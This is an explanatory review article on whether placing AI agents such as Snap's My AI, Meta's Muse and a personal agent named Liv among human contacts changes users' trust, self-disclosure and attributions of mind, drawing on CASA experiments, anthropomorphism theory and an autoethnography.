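# How placing AI agents among human contacts affects trust, self-disclosure and belief in their intentions

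## What it means to place an AI agent among human contacts

An AI agent is a program that converses in ordinary language and can carry out tasks for its user. At first, most people used such programs by opening a web page or a separate app. Since 2023, companies that run messaging and social apps have also put agents in inboxes, group chats and feeds, where people expect other people. An agent's *placement* is its position in a user's social software. The open question is whether placement, apart from how the agent writes, changes how people behave towards the agent, how much they trust it, what they tell it and whether they believe it has intentions.

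### My AI and Muse

On 27 February 2023 Snap, the company behind the photo-messaging app Snapchat, released My AI, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT technology. Snap pinned it to the top of the chat tab, where users would write to it much as they write to friends. Papachristou (2023), in *Snapchat is getting into the AI game with an OpenAI/GPT-powered chatbot*, reported that it was available at first only to Snapchat Plus subscribers, who paid $3.99 a month, and that Snap planned to extend it to all 750 million monthly users.

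Snap did widen the release. *ChatGPT now also on Snapchat*, guidance for parents and teachers on the European Union website Better Internet for Kids, describes what ordinary users then found. The AI appeared at the top of their friends list, as if it were their most important contact, even if they had never written to it. They could rename it, change its avatar, send it photos and add it to groups, but they could not move it, and only paying subscribers could remove it without an unofficial workaround. Many App Store reviewers complained about this.

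Muse came three and a half years later and does much more. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026 as a personal agent that fills in forms, books travel, sends email and makes purchases, checking with the user before sensitive steps. Meta promised in its launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), that talking to the agent "works just like messaging another person", in Muse's own app or in WhatsApp. Users can name it, create an avatar for it and set how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

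On 24 November 2026 Muse also became a thread in the Instagram inbox. Meta announced the change on Threads, its text-based network (Europa Press, *Meta comienza a integrar su agente de IA Muse*, 2026). The feature launched first in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore, where users have to connect their Instagram and Muse accounts before using it. Muse then appears as an ordinary chat thread, and the same conversation shows up as a side chat in the Muse app (Faisal, *Meta Brings Muse Into Instagram DMs*, 2026). Users can forward a holiday reel and ask for an itinerary, or send a recipe video and get a grocery list. They can also have Muse summarise their latest conversations, according to TechRadar's *Meta slides Muse AI into Instagram direct messages*.

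American users could already message Muse in WhatsApp in September, before it entered Instagram. Also on 24 November, Meta separately launched Muse in the United Kingdom, where users got the agent but, as of that week, no Instagram thread.

### Four placements

AI agents now appear in four kinds of place, which differ in how many of the interface features used for human contacts they also use for the agent. The three features that matter most are the row in a list, the notification and the box where the user types a reply. Products vary, but the typical arrangement is as follows.

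| Placement | Row | Notification | Reply box | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate app | None among friends, only an app icon | Under the product's name | Its own, though usually built like a messenger's | Muse's own app |
| Contact list | In the same list as friends | Same form as a friend's message | Same as for a friend | My AI; Muse in WhatsApp and Instagram |
| Group chat | The group's row, which also stands for its human members | The group's | One box reaches the people and the agent together | My AI, once a user adds it to a group |
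| Public feed | A profile, with posts among other people's posts | Same form as any account's reply or mention | The comment box under a post | An AI account that posts or answers |

Someone who opens a separate AI app has decided to consult a machine. When the agent is in a contact list, users see it while looking for a friend, without having made that decision. In a group chat, the other members can read whatever anyone writes to the agent, and usually one member has added it for the whole group. In a public feed, users can come across an AI account they didn't choose to see, and may not realise what it is unless the platform attaches an *AI label*, a notice that the account or message comes from an AI.

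Each of these features is a *placement cue*, a sign in where the agent appears that it belongs with human contacts. A phone number is another. *Conversational cues* are human-like features of the chat itself, such as a first name, informal language or a typing indicator. An agent can have either kind without the other. A terse, nameless bot can appear in the inbox between a sister and a colleague, and a chatty character with a name and a face can be in a separate app. Experimenters can easily change what a bot writes, but changing where it appears in someone's actual messaging app usually takes the platform's cooperation.

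Placement also affects *source orientation*, meaning who the user thinks is speaking. A My AI user could attribute a message to the bot or to Snap, the company behind it. If a friend has added the bot to a group, its remarks may also seem partly the friend's doing. Users who think the bot is speaking may consider only whether it seems nice, whereas those who attribute its messages to Snap have a company to be wary of.

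### What users do, believe, trust and tell

People can treat an agent in their inbox "like a person" in four ways, and they may do so in some ways but not others.

Social behaviour is what users do towards the agent, such as greeting it, thanking it or apologising for a late reply. Stated belief is what they say when asked whether the agent has goals or means what it writes. Trust is their willingness to rely on the agent, which can mean relying on the quality of what it says and does or on how the data it receives is handled. Self-disclosure is what users reveal about themselves. Snap's launch warning for My AI addressed self-disclosure and trust separately, telling people to "not share any secrets" with it and not to rely on it for advice.

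The four can vary independently. For example, someone might tell a bot about a drinking problem because no person is listening, yet have little trust in its advice. Someone else might let Muse book every flight but never tell it how they feel.

The goal is *calibrated trust*, which matches how reliable the system is and what it does with data, rather than simply more trust. An agent's row in the inbox shows neither of these things. Better Internet for Kids told parents that Snapchat saved everything users sent to My AI and used it to personalise content and advertising. Meta wrote at Muse's launch that it does not share conversations with its advertising systems, and that people can opt out of having their interactions train its models. Two agents can therefore appear in the same kind of row, under the same kind of name, and handle data quite differently. A user who trusts both equally because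 they look alike in the inbox has misjudged at least one of them.

*Agency attribution*, a common term in this research, means treating or describing a system as something that has goals and acts on them. The term covers both of the first two outcomes, behaviour and belief, so readers of a study that reports it need to check which one the researchers measured. *Anthropomorphism* is broader and means ascribing any human trait, feeling or intention to something that is not human. *Social presence* is the feeling of being in contact with someone. Because it is a feeling rather than an opinion, it can come and go within a minute. For example, a caller may have it with an automated voice on a phone line and lose it at the first menu.

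### Minds, stances and saying please

Psychologists have a standard way of measuring how much mind people see in something, which separates experience from agency. Experience is the capacity to feel things like hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency is the capacity to act, which includes self-control, memory, moral reasoning and communication. These dimensions come from a 2007 study in which Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people compare pairs of characters, among them a baby, a dog, God and a robot, on capacities such as feeling pain or planning ahead. People rated the robot as having some agency and almost no experience. The distinction matters for Muse because a single question about whether an AI "has a mind" would lump together users with different beliefs. A user who rates Muse high on agency is not obviously mistaken, since it does carry out plans over days and comes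 back when it needs approval. A user who thinks it feels hurt when she ignores it is assuming much more.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. He contrasted this with the design stance, which involves predicting from how the thing was built to work. For example, a user might correctly predict that Muse won't send an email yet by reasoning that it wants her approval. The design explanation is that Meta has built a separate program, the Sentinel, which must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet and which asks the user for permission when needed. Both explanations lead to the same prediction, but the first is much quicker to use. People therefore readily take the intentional stance towards chess computers as well as colleagues, and they can do so without believing that the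 machine really wants something.

Now suppose this user types "Could you find me a hotel in Osaka, please?" and adds "thanks!" when the list arrives. A friend looking over her shoulder asks if Muse minds when people are rude. "Of course not," she says, "it's a program." Her behaviour is consistent with her answer. She treats Muse socially and may well be taking the intentional stance, but she would rate it near zero on the experience scale and flatly denies that it minds rudeness. Psychologists use the term "computers as social actors" (CASA) for the general pattern of people applying social rules to machines they know are machines.

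In *Rethinking personhood and agency*, Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026) collect studies in which people thank navigation systems for a safe arrival and express sympathy for robotic vacuum cleaners. They conclude that people increasingly relate to AI in ways normally reserved for beings with intentions, beliefs and, at least implicitly in many cases, personhood. Implicit attributions are hard to establish, because people may thank a machine out of belief or out of habit, and an observer can't tell which from the thanks alone. Their broader point still holds, that attributions have consequences whatever the machine is really like. They cite evidence that people who perceive more agency in an AI system feel less in control themselves, even when their actual control has not changed.

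The same article summarises a theory by Nicholas Epley and colleagues that anthropomorphism is more likely when people apply what they know about humans to something they don't understand, want to explain or control something unpredictable, or want social connection. Epley and colleagues were not writing about inboxes, but the first and third conditions suggest how placement could matter. People already use their knowledge of other people when they look at a list of friends, and they often open it because they want company. Placing an AI agent there may therefore make anthropomorphism more likely, but this reasoning is not evidence that it does.

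### Why placement is hard to isolate

The effect of placement is hard to isolate because no company ships placement on its own. Snap put My AI at the top of the chat list and, in the same release, trained it to have a "unique tone and personality". If users warmed to it, either the position or the tone may have been the cause. Muse is even harder to study because users choose its name, avatar and manner. The persona therefore differs from one inbox to the next, and the people who build an elaborate one are probably not typical.

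Snapchat added My AI to chat lists by default, and most users never asked for it, so a count of people who wrote to it mixes real interest with curiosity about an unfamiliar new entry and presumably some accidental taps. Forcing the agent into a position in the list may even have a negative effect, as irritated App Store reviews suggest, although people who write reviews are self-selected and often cross. Giving everyone the same agent on an app with hundreds of millions of users also makes its effects hard to measure, because hardly anyone is left for comparison and people pick up opinions about the bot from friends who have it too.

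The platform's reputation can also raise or lower trust in the agent. The National (2026) observed that Meta was advertising Muse as safe, secure and private, qualities that critics had found lacking in its earlier products. On the day of the British launch, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The regulator had reminded Meta before the launch that people must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, and Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. A British user who reports distrusting Muse in a survey may be expressing distrust of Meta. Studies of trust in My AI have the same difficulty separating it from trust in Snap.

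A clean test would hold all this fixed by using one model with one persona and one set of instructions, randomly assigning people to meet it either in a separate app or as a row among their friends, and measuring the four outcomes separately. Short of that, the Muse rollout offers some rough comparisons. All five countries got the Instagram thread, but Bell (2026) reported in *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* that Instagram also began prompting people to use Muse on saved content only in the United States and Canada, so Mexico, Japan and Singapore got the thread without those prompts. Britain got the agent on the same day without the thread. Because the rollout was gradual, for a few days some users had Muse in the inbox while others in the same country did not.

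None of these comparisons is close to random assignment. Countries differ in much besides the prompt, British users were trying Muse for the first time and under regulatory scrutiny, and a few days is little time to develop trust. The requirement to connect accounts is probably the most serious flaw, because the people who have the thread are largely those who already wanted Muse. They were presumably readier than most to trust it before it appeared among their friends.

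## Why people treat machines socially

Without a clean test of placement, the best starting point is older laboratory work on why people treat machines socially at all. Much of it comes from Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues. In the early 1990s they looked for signs that experienced computer users were polite to ordinary desktop computers. Nass (1992) reported in the talk *Computers Are Social Actors* that these users judged computers by rules they would apply to people, such as the rule that praise from others is worth more than self-praise. A 1994 paper of the same name by Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber gave the research programme its initials, CASA.

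The computers in these experiments had almost nothing human about them. If people are polite to a computer that displays plain text, they will presumably be polite to an agent that has a name and answers in full sentences, whether it appears in their inbox or elsewhere. Placing the agent among human contacts could then only add to an existing effect. If the early results were fragile, that existing effect may be much smaller.

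### Rating a computer to its face

The best-known CASA experiment applies a rule of everyday politeness to computers. A teacher who asks her own students how the lesson went will mostly hear that it went well. If someone else asks, the answers will be less kind and more varied, because fewer students will give the same polite reply. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, put a computer in the teacher's place. They had 22 people learn about various topics with a computer in a laboratory, all following the same procedure.

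1. The participant sat at a computer that showed only text and buttons, and read 20 facts about Americans, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date.
2. After each fact, the participant clicked to show how much of it they had already known. They believed that the computer chose further facts to suit them, but everyone got the same facts in the same order.
3. The computer gave a test, marked it, and displayed a message saying that it had done a great job as a tutor.
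4. Half the participants then rated the session on that same computer. The other half answered identical questions on a second computer across the room. The questions asked how well 22 adjectives, including "accurate", "friendly" and "helpful", described the session.

People who answered on the computer that had taught them were more positive on 20 of the 22 adjectives than people who answered on a different machine, and their answers varied less. The groups differed only in which machine they answered on.

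The position of the second computer might have affected the results, so Reeves and Nass replaced it with a paper questionnaire. People were again kinder when they answered on the original computer. In a version with voices, people were still polite, but no more so than with text. Nass, Moon and Carney published a journal version in 1999, with 30 people in a text experiment and 30 in a voice experiment. Both experiments compared answers given on the same computer, a different computer and paper, and both had the same result.

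### Why Nass called it mindless

None of the participants guessed that the study was about politeness. When Reeves and Nass told them the prediction after the experiment, all of them said that they had not changed their ratings to be polite to a computer and never would. The participants used computers daily, and many wrote their own programs. Reeves and Nass had picked them because they were the people least likely to think that a computer has feelings.

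From this they reasoned that the politeness must have come from a habit so well learned that it is automatic. It could not have come from a belief about the computer, they argued, because participants neither held that belief nor knew they were being polite. In their account, people can stop themselves by thinking about it, much as a frightened cinema-goer can repeat that it's only a film, but this takes effort and is hard to keep up.

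Nass and Moon turned this into a general theory in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000). By "mindless" they mean that a few cues make people follow a script they learned with other people, without considering the facts that would make it inappropriate. The article reports that people apply social categories such as gender to computers, return favours to them, and think a television set offers better content if it is presented as a specialist set. Nass and Moon denied that anthropomorphism could explain these results, because they took the word to mean a sincere belief that the machine is like a person. Nass had used the word for his own findings in 1992. Most researchers now use it more loosely, and some have argued that people can anthropomorphise mindlessly too.

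The participants' denials are good evidence that they didn't knowingly flatter the machine, but weaker evidence about what caused the ratings. People are often wrong about why they answered as they did, and few programmers would like admitting to a researcher that they had been polite to a computer. A non-social explanation also fits the ratings. Someone still at the screen where they just learned 20 facts may remember the session more vividly, and perhaps more fondly, than someone who has moved to another computer or picked up a pencil. The second computer and the paper questionnaire don't rule this out, because both take the participant away from the original screen.

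Colleagues suggested to Reeves and Nass that participants were being polite to whoever wrote the program. Reeves and Nass answered that no participants reported thinking about a programmer. The people who used two computers also assumed that one programmer had written the software for both, so politeness to the programmer should have raised the ratings on either machine. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this directly by giving everyone the same interaction and telling some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with the programmer. The two groups responded differently, and the study concluded that people normally address the machine itself.

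People may also respond to the brand behind a machine. In experiments on returning favours, Americans gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one. Japanese participants also returned the favour to a second computer, provided it was the same brand as the first. Similarly, some users would presumably carry goodwill or a grudge from Muse in WhatsApp to Muse in Instagram, and perhaps to Meta's other products.

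### Does it still happen?

In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar published *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, a direct replication of the 1994 experiment. According to *One size fits all?*, an article on how people cooperate with robots, her participants no longer interacted with the computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggested that people may respond socially only to emerging technology. A computer that taught and tested its user was unusual in 1994, but most participants in 2023 had presumably used desktops since childhood.

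Novelty can't be the only condition, though, because the effect had already failed on devices that were new to their users. *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* describes an experiment in which 25 people did seven tasks on a handheld organiser or an early smartphone. None of them had used such an organiser before. They listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present, the opposite of what politeness would predict. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, tested a variant with a robot, a much more novel and human-like machine, and found the effect less robust than earlier work had suggested.

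The original experiments were also small, with only about ten people per condition in the journal versions. With 22 people in two groups of 11, a difference is significant on a standard two-sided test only if the two averages are at least about 0.9 standard deviations apart. (A standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary, and psychologists usually call a gap of 0.8 large.) Experiments this small therefore tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so somebody who repeats them with more people should expect a smaller effect even if nothing about computers has changed.

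The politeness test also includes no human tutor, so it can show that people give a computer some consideration, but not that they give it as much as they would give a person, which is what the phrase "media equal real life" suggests. Experiments that made this comparison found a difference. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, had people type to a partner whose replies were scripted, and told some that the partner was a program and others that it was a person in the next room. Those who thought they had a human partner did much more to build a relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that interviewees tried harder to please and engage an interviewer they took to be human than one they took to be a computer.

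These results are compatible with the original ones. A person can be politer to a tutoring computer than to a sheet of paper and still be far less polite to it than to a teacher. Similarly, people can treat an agent in their inbox socially and still treat it quite differently from the friends listed beside it.

One response to Heyselaar is that modern chatbots should revive the effect. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that CASA should apply to large language models (LLMs), which power these chatbots, because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop could. This is a plausible reason to expect the effect, but recent evidence on politeness is mixed. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites 2025 work by Lazebnik and colleagues showing that people become less polite to AI over the course of an interaction, and that this decline is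 faster than between humans. It also cites a 2023 study by Lumer and Buschmeier, in which people softened their requests to human partners but were more direct and commanding with AI. Yet users judge polite systems more trustworthy.

Counting "please" and "thank you" is also a worse test of whether people treat machines socially than it was in 1994, when politeness couldn't improve the facts a NeXT computer presented. *Talking Past the Machine* reports evidence that rude prompts make language models perform worse, although extreme politeness doesn't reliably help. A user who types "please" may be following a habit learned with people, or may have heard that it gets better answers. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing how users rate a chatbot when it asks for the rating itself and when another chatbot asks, because users gain nothing from giving a kind rating.

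The effects of long use are even harder to predict. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the CASA experiments typically involved single interactions with computers that followed fixed rules and remembered nothing. People might keep treating an agent socially if it remembers last week's conversation, even though they would stop doing so with a desktop. They might also get as used to the agent as they are to a search box and stop treating it socially.

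The explanation that the effect was always modest seems the stronger of the two, because it accounts for the results with handheld devices and the robot as well as Heyselaar's desktops. It still allows for some effect, and a failed desktop experiment doesn't show that nobody responds socially to a machine that can hold a conversation.

### Three reasons to see a person

CASA does little to explain when people will respond socially to machines. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), discussed earlier in connection with the inbox, tries to explain this variation. It proposes three causes of anthropomorphism, and each leads to a prediction about an agent placed among friends, though not always the one a designer would expect.

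People know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so they apply that knowledge to other agents when it comes to mind and seems to fit. Epley and colleagues call this *elicited agent knowledge*. Seeing an agent in a list of friends may bring knowledge about humans to mind, but whether it seems to fit depends on the agent. A table of flight times that arrives in half a second, for example, strongly suggests that it doesn't. The effect of placement should therefore be strongest in the first days, for people who know little about chatbots, and fade as they learn how the agent behaves.

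A separate cause is *effectance motivation*, the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz treats seeing human qualities in things as one way of making sense of them. An agent that behaves erratically gives its user more to explain, and "it's in a mood" is a quick explanation. The agent's placement makes little difference to this. An erratic agent should still prompt such explanations in its own app, and a reliable one should prompt few even at the top of the chat list.

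The third cause is *sociality motivation*, the wish for company, so lonely people should anthropomorphise more. An agent in an inbox appears alongside friends who could also satisfy that wish. Someone who has just had three replies from her sister has less need of a chatbot's company than someone using a companion app alone at midnight. Under this theory, placing an agent among friends could therefore reduce anthropomorphism as well as increase it, depending on whether the friends answer.

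The same psychologists later tested two of these causes with animals. Lonelier people were more likely to see human traits in their pets, and people with a strong need for control were more likely to see them in an animal that behaved unpredictably. These results support the theory, but a dog is alive and has some kind of mind, so applying the findings to chatbots requires separate evidence.

### What names, faces and tone add

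Nass's own list of likely triggers included using language, having a voice or a face, showing emotion, replying based on what the user has said, attending to the user, acting with some independence, and doing a job that people usually do. He expected machines with more of these features to draw broader and stronger social responses. A tutoring program from the 1990s had perhaps three of them and Muse has nearly all, but the list doesn't include being placed next to human contacts.

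Most experiments since have tested conversational cues. Two questionnaires that Kim and Sundar both used in 2012 are helpful for understanding these experiments. One, taken from a 2006 article by Powers and Kiesler, asks directly whether the system seems human-like or machine-like, natural or unnatural, lifelike or artificial. Researchers call what it measures *mindful anthropomorphism*. The other, which Kim and Sundar created, asks how well adjectives such as "likeable", "sociable", "friendly" and "personal" describe the system. What it measures is called *mindless anthropomorphism*, on the theory that people who would never call a machine human may still describe it in human terms.

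Theo Araujo's 2018 experiment compared a customer chatbot that had a human name and informal language with one that didn't. The human-like version scored higher on both questionnaires but did not increase social presence. Go and Sundar found in 2019 that social presence rose when a chatbot's replies were more interactive, whereas a human picture or a label identifying the agent had no effect on it. In a 2020 experiment by Schuetzler and colleagues, giving a chatbot better conversational skills also increased social presence. People seem to feel accompanied when a chatbot follows what they are saying.

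Adding human-like cues doesn't always make a chatbot seem more human. In an online experiment published in 2021, Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl combined three groups of cues: a human identity, human-like wording, and non-verbal signals such as emojis and typing delays. Non-verbal signals alone made the chatbot seem less human, and helped only when combined with a human identity or human-like wording. The task and the person's general tendency to anthropomorphise also mattered. If placement works like another cue, listing an agent among a user's friends could likewise backfire when the agent writes mechanically, though Seeger and colleagues didn't test placement.

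A meta-analysis by Markus Blut and colleagues, also from 2021, pooled 108 samples with 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots, chatbots and other AI. People who saw a system as more human-like tended to be more willing to use it, mainly because they also saw it as more intelligent and useful. Rapport and similar feelings explained less of this link, and its strength varied with the type of robot and service. Most of these systems served customers, so the finding may not apply to agents that people chat with socially.

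Language models make far larger experiments possible. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports one with 2,400 people in several countries. It compared four versions of a chatbot that varied in design characteristics and in how sociable the conversation was. People whose chatbot was high on both rated it 0.386 points more "humanlike" than people whose chatbot was low on both (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). If the four groups were about equal in size, that is roughly a third of a standard deviation, so a person drawn at random from the first group would give a higher rating than one drawn from the second about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

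The full combination produced a rise in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in every country. Changing only the design or only the sociability had more mixed effects, near zero or negative in some countries, which fits what Seeger and colleagues found. Perceptions of the abilities that matter for factual accuracy did not change. The effects on engagement and trust, discussed in the section on trust and self-disclosure, also differed between countries.

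An attempt to make a chatbot as human-like as possible changed answers to the most direct question about human-likeness by a third of a standard deviation. It would be surprising if listing an AI agent among human contacts had a much larger effect. An effect of a sixth of a standard deviation would still be worth knowing about in an app with hundreds of millions of users, but researchers would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most studies in this field are much smaller.

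These studies also tend to test cues in bundles. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, a recent experiment on AI health advisers, explicitly told participants that the adviser was an AI. The article argues that such a notice leaves the human-like cues in place but may change how people interpret them. An AI label on an inbox thread would presumably work in a similar way, leaving the name, picture and row in place.

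### Explaining a lie

A higher "humanlike" rating doesn't mean that anyone believes the chatbot has a mind. Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, measured belief in two ways in the same people. They built a scripted Facebook Messenger chatbot named Allen, with a human-like picture, typing indicators and message delays of one to six seconds. It made small talk, then asked 137 Koreans, mostly in their twenties, about a stressful event with another person. Some got only the questions, some also got advice, and some also got sympathy and encouragement.

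In a survey afterwards, participants rated statements such as that Allen could think by itself or feel pain, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average on this explicit measure was 2.9, so on the whole people denied that Allen had such abilities. Participants then saw a cartoon in which Allen receives a present it didn't want and says that it likes it, and they wrote down why Allen said so. For this implicit measure, two raters looked for mental states in the answers, counting "It might not want to hurt the giver's feelings" but not "the algorithm made it respond that way". Of the 137 people, 83 explained the lie by a mental state.

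Lee and Hahn don't report how many people described a mind in the cartoon while denying on the scale that Allen had one, but their figures are enough to calculate a minimum. They divided people into those who scored above 3 on the explicit scale and those who scored 3 or below. The article gives 82 people in the higher group and 55 in the lower, but it seems to have reversed the two sizes. The higher group rated the effectiveness of the chatbot's messages 5.1 on average, and the lower group 3.9. With 55 people in the higher group and 82 in the lower, the overall average is 4.4, as the article reports, but with the printed sizes it is 4.6. The degrees of freedom in the article's statistical test also fit only the reversed sizes. So 83 people described a mind in the cartoon and only about 55 attributed one to Allen on the scale, which means that at least 28 people, a fifth of the sample, described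 a mind in the cartoon but didn't attribute one to Allen on the scale.

CASA would predict this pattern, which resembles the user who thanks Muse but says it is only a program. But the cartoon makes it easy to describe a mental state, because readers learn that Allen wanted a different present and "it was being tactful" is a natural way to finish the story. Children explain the behaviour of cartoon mice in the same way. The implicit measure may partly capture willingness to go along with a story, which is close to what Dennett called the intentional stance and doesn't require belief. Still, 54 people declined to describe a mental state, even though the survey had just asked them whether Allen could feel pain.

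People who attributed a mind to Allen found its messages more effective, by 0.50 standard deviations on the implicit measure and 1.09 on the explicit one. Among people who had explained the lie without mentioning a mental state, those who got sympathy rated the messages 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for those who got only questions. People who had described a mental state rated the messages 4.5 in both cases. Sympathy apparently put people off when they didn't treat Allen as having feelings, but advice did not.

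Lee and Hahn measured how much mind people attributed to Allen but did not manipulate it, so the direction of causation is unclear. People who enjoyed the conversation may have attributed more mind to Allen because of it. Everyone met Allen in Messenger, so the study can't show whether the app itself contributed.

### What the questionnaires measure

Nearly all of this evidence depends on people rating how human, friendly or present a machine seemed. In November 2019, interviewers in the Netherlands had 24 people use customer service chatbots and then explain their answers to similar questions, and the explanations make the scores harder to interpret.

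Of the four adjectives people used to rate the chatbots, "friendly" was the easiest. They took it to be about the chatbot's wording and mostly gave high marks. For "personal", some considered whether the bot had used their name and others whether it had answered their particular question. One man gave a chatbot 9 out of 10 for friendliness and 1 for being personal. Some thought "social" couldn't apply to a machine, while others gave an 8 because the bot was clear and handy. Averaging the four ratings into one anthropomorphism score therefore mixes judgements about tone, personal data, competence and whether a machine can be social.

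The label "mindless" is also misleading, because a scale that asks people to reflect on how sociable a chatbot was can't easily detect something they do without reflecting. The more direct scale, from robot-like to human-like, mixes people's beliefs about what the thing is with their opinions of its design, so two users could give the same score for opposite reasons. People who knew they had used a machine often marked somewhere in the middle, reasoning that it was a robot but that somebody had made it act nicely.

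Questionnaires on social presence overlap with those on both kinds of anthropomorphism. A common item, "I felt as if it was a social being", is hard to tell apart from rating the chatbot "sociable". In one experiment comparing a chatbot with a website, scores for social presence and the two kinds of anthropomorphism correlated so highly that the researchers kept only one of them. When a study reports that human-likeness increases social presence, and through it trust, part of that effect may come from measuring the same thing twice. In the interviews, people could describe a feeling of company in their own words without calling the bot human. One man, who was critical of the human tone, still said that he and the chatbot wanted something together but couldn't find the solution.

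The standard questionnaires also omit source orientation, although the other answers depend on it. Two of the 24 interviewees thought they had been writing to a human. One of them, a 78-year-old woman, had used a police chatbot called Wout to report noise and took him for a police officer. If she had rated Wout as highly human-like, the rating would have reflected that mistake rather than anthropomorphism. The other 22 concluded that they had been writing to something automated, which they variously called a robot, a digital assistant, an algorithm, a computer or a server. Many worked this out from the speed of the replies or from a wrong answer, and several noticed the chatbot's own introduction only when the interviewer asked about it. Using a bot's name also didn't reliably show what people believed it was. When the interviewer pointed out to one man that he kept saying "Nina", he replied,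 "Nina is a computer for me. Computers can have a name too."

The list of possible sources is longer for an agent in the inbox, since a user may have in mind the agent, the underlying model, the platform, or an employee who can read the messages. A high friendliness score for Muse would show that people like its tone, but not whom they think they are writing to. To find that out, a researcher has to ask open questions about what just happened and who was on the other side, and avoid the word "chatbot" until people have answered, as the Dutch interviewers did.

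## An AI in the contact list or the public feed

The experiments on names, faces and tone varied a chatbot's characteristics but not where people encountered it. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, argue that where people encounter it now matters most. They say an agent with its own phone number, an entry in the user's contacts and a place in the group chat comes to seem like somebody, even if the same model in a browser tab never would. Their evidence comes from a single agent, which Leonardo Borges built for himself and then introduced to his friends.

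### Six markers and one agent

Borges, an engineer, built the agent in February 2026 and named it Liv. It runs on Claude, Anthropic's language model. He had used Claude, ChatGPT and similar products daily for years without becoming attached to them. He kept telling himself that Liv was a tool, but it didn't feel like one. He and Gill attribute the difference to six "identity markers".

| Marker | What it meant for Liv | Type of cue |
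|---|---|---|
| Naming | A human first name | Conversational |
| Visual identity | A portrait, shown where friends have their photos | Both, since it appears in the chat and in the list |
| Contact presence | A phone number and an entry in Borges's contacts | Placement |
| Personality derivation | Jokes and tone modelled on Borges's own | Conversational |
| Social co-presence | Membership of nine group chats | Placement |
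| Persistence | Memory that lasts across days and conversations | Neither; a separate app can remember too |

Borges and Gill call four of these "infrastructural": the portrait in the contact list, contact presence, social co-presence and persistence. They note that earlier studies tested almost nothing of this kind. *Living up to the chatbot hype* (Araujo, 2018), for instance, varied only what people saw inside the chat window. They cite Heyselaar's failure to replicate the politeness effect on desktop computers as a sign that people now need stronger prompting before they respond socially. They conclude that a place among the user's contacts provides enough prompting, while conversational cues no longer do. The inference from desktop computers to chatbots is weak, though, because conversational cues still made chatbots seem somewhat more human in the 2025 experiment with 2,400 people, without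 any change in placement.

According to Borges and Gill, no single marker is enough to make people reclassify the agent, but the markers together are. Once people have reclassified it, they apply a whole set of social habits at once, calling it by name, saying "she" and expecting it to acknowledge them.

### What two months with Liv can show

The method is autoethnography, in which researchers systematically study their own experience. Borges used Liv for two months in group chats on WhatsApp and Signal with 15 to 20 people. He exported about 16,000 messages from seven conversations, including some from before Liv arrived, and kept a journal. Twelve group members answered open questions in an online form. Borges coded all of this himself, picking excerpts that illustrated or complicated his categories. The study had no control condition. He also runs Liv4All, a subscription service based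 on the same agent. He and Gill disclose this and tell readers to discount their claims accordingly.

None of the twelve called Liv "just a tool" without qualifying it, but twelve people are too few to settle whether others would. If one person in five would say it, a random sample of twelve would include no such person about 7% of the time. The twelve were also not a random sample. They were friends of the builder who had stayed in groups with his agent and had met Liv mostly there, so their answers are weak evidence about the effect of listing an AI among someone's contacts.

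The evidence about the contact list is mainly Borges's own recollection. Liv got its name and personality on 8 February, entered its first group chat through Borges's account on 9 February, and got its own number on 12 February. The portrait came next, and Liv's access to calendar and email grew through February and March. Borges remembers seeing "Liv" between real people in his contacts and thinking "oh, she's here now", but he says the moment wasn't dramatic. He thinks the most likely turning point was social co-presence, when his friends began treating Liv as a participant. He and Gill acknowledge that the markers arrived within weeks of each other, so their effects couldn't be separated afterwards.

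Liv and ordinary Claude also differed in what they could do, which is a further problem with comparing them. Borges gave both the same brief for renaming a newsletter. Claude suggested names but couldn't check whether the web domains were available, whereas Liv checked, compared prices and bought one. Liv also sent reminders before bills were due, which an ordinary chatbot couldn't do. Borges and Gill treat these as differences in identity because the underlying model was the same. But most users would call buying a domain a capability, and an agent that completes tasks might seem more like a person wherever it appears.

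Two of their own examples also suggest that placing an AI among human contacts is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to bond with it. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o, thousands of users mourned it as a lost personality, although they had met it in OpenAI's product and not among their friends. When somebody summoned Meta AI, Meta's standard assistant, into a group chat that already included Liv, a member told Meta AI to leave. Both agents were in the same chat, so something other than placement made Liv welcome. However, this was a single incident, and Borges was not a neutral observer.

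### What would refute the theory

Borges and Gill list the results that would count against their claims. One is an agent with all six markers whose users reliably fail to talk about it or treat it as an entity. Another is such talk occurring at comparable rates among users of agents that have no contact entry and belong to no groups. They say this would damage their central distinction most, because it would mean that conversational cues were producing the talk. The all-or-nothing claim would fail if the signs of social treatment changed separately, for example if people began saying "she" without coming to expect any acknowledgement.

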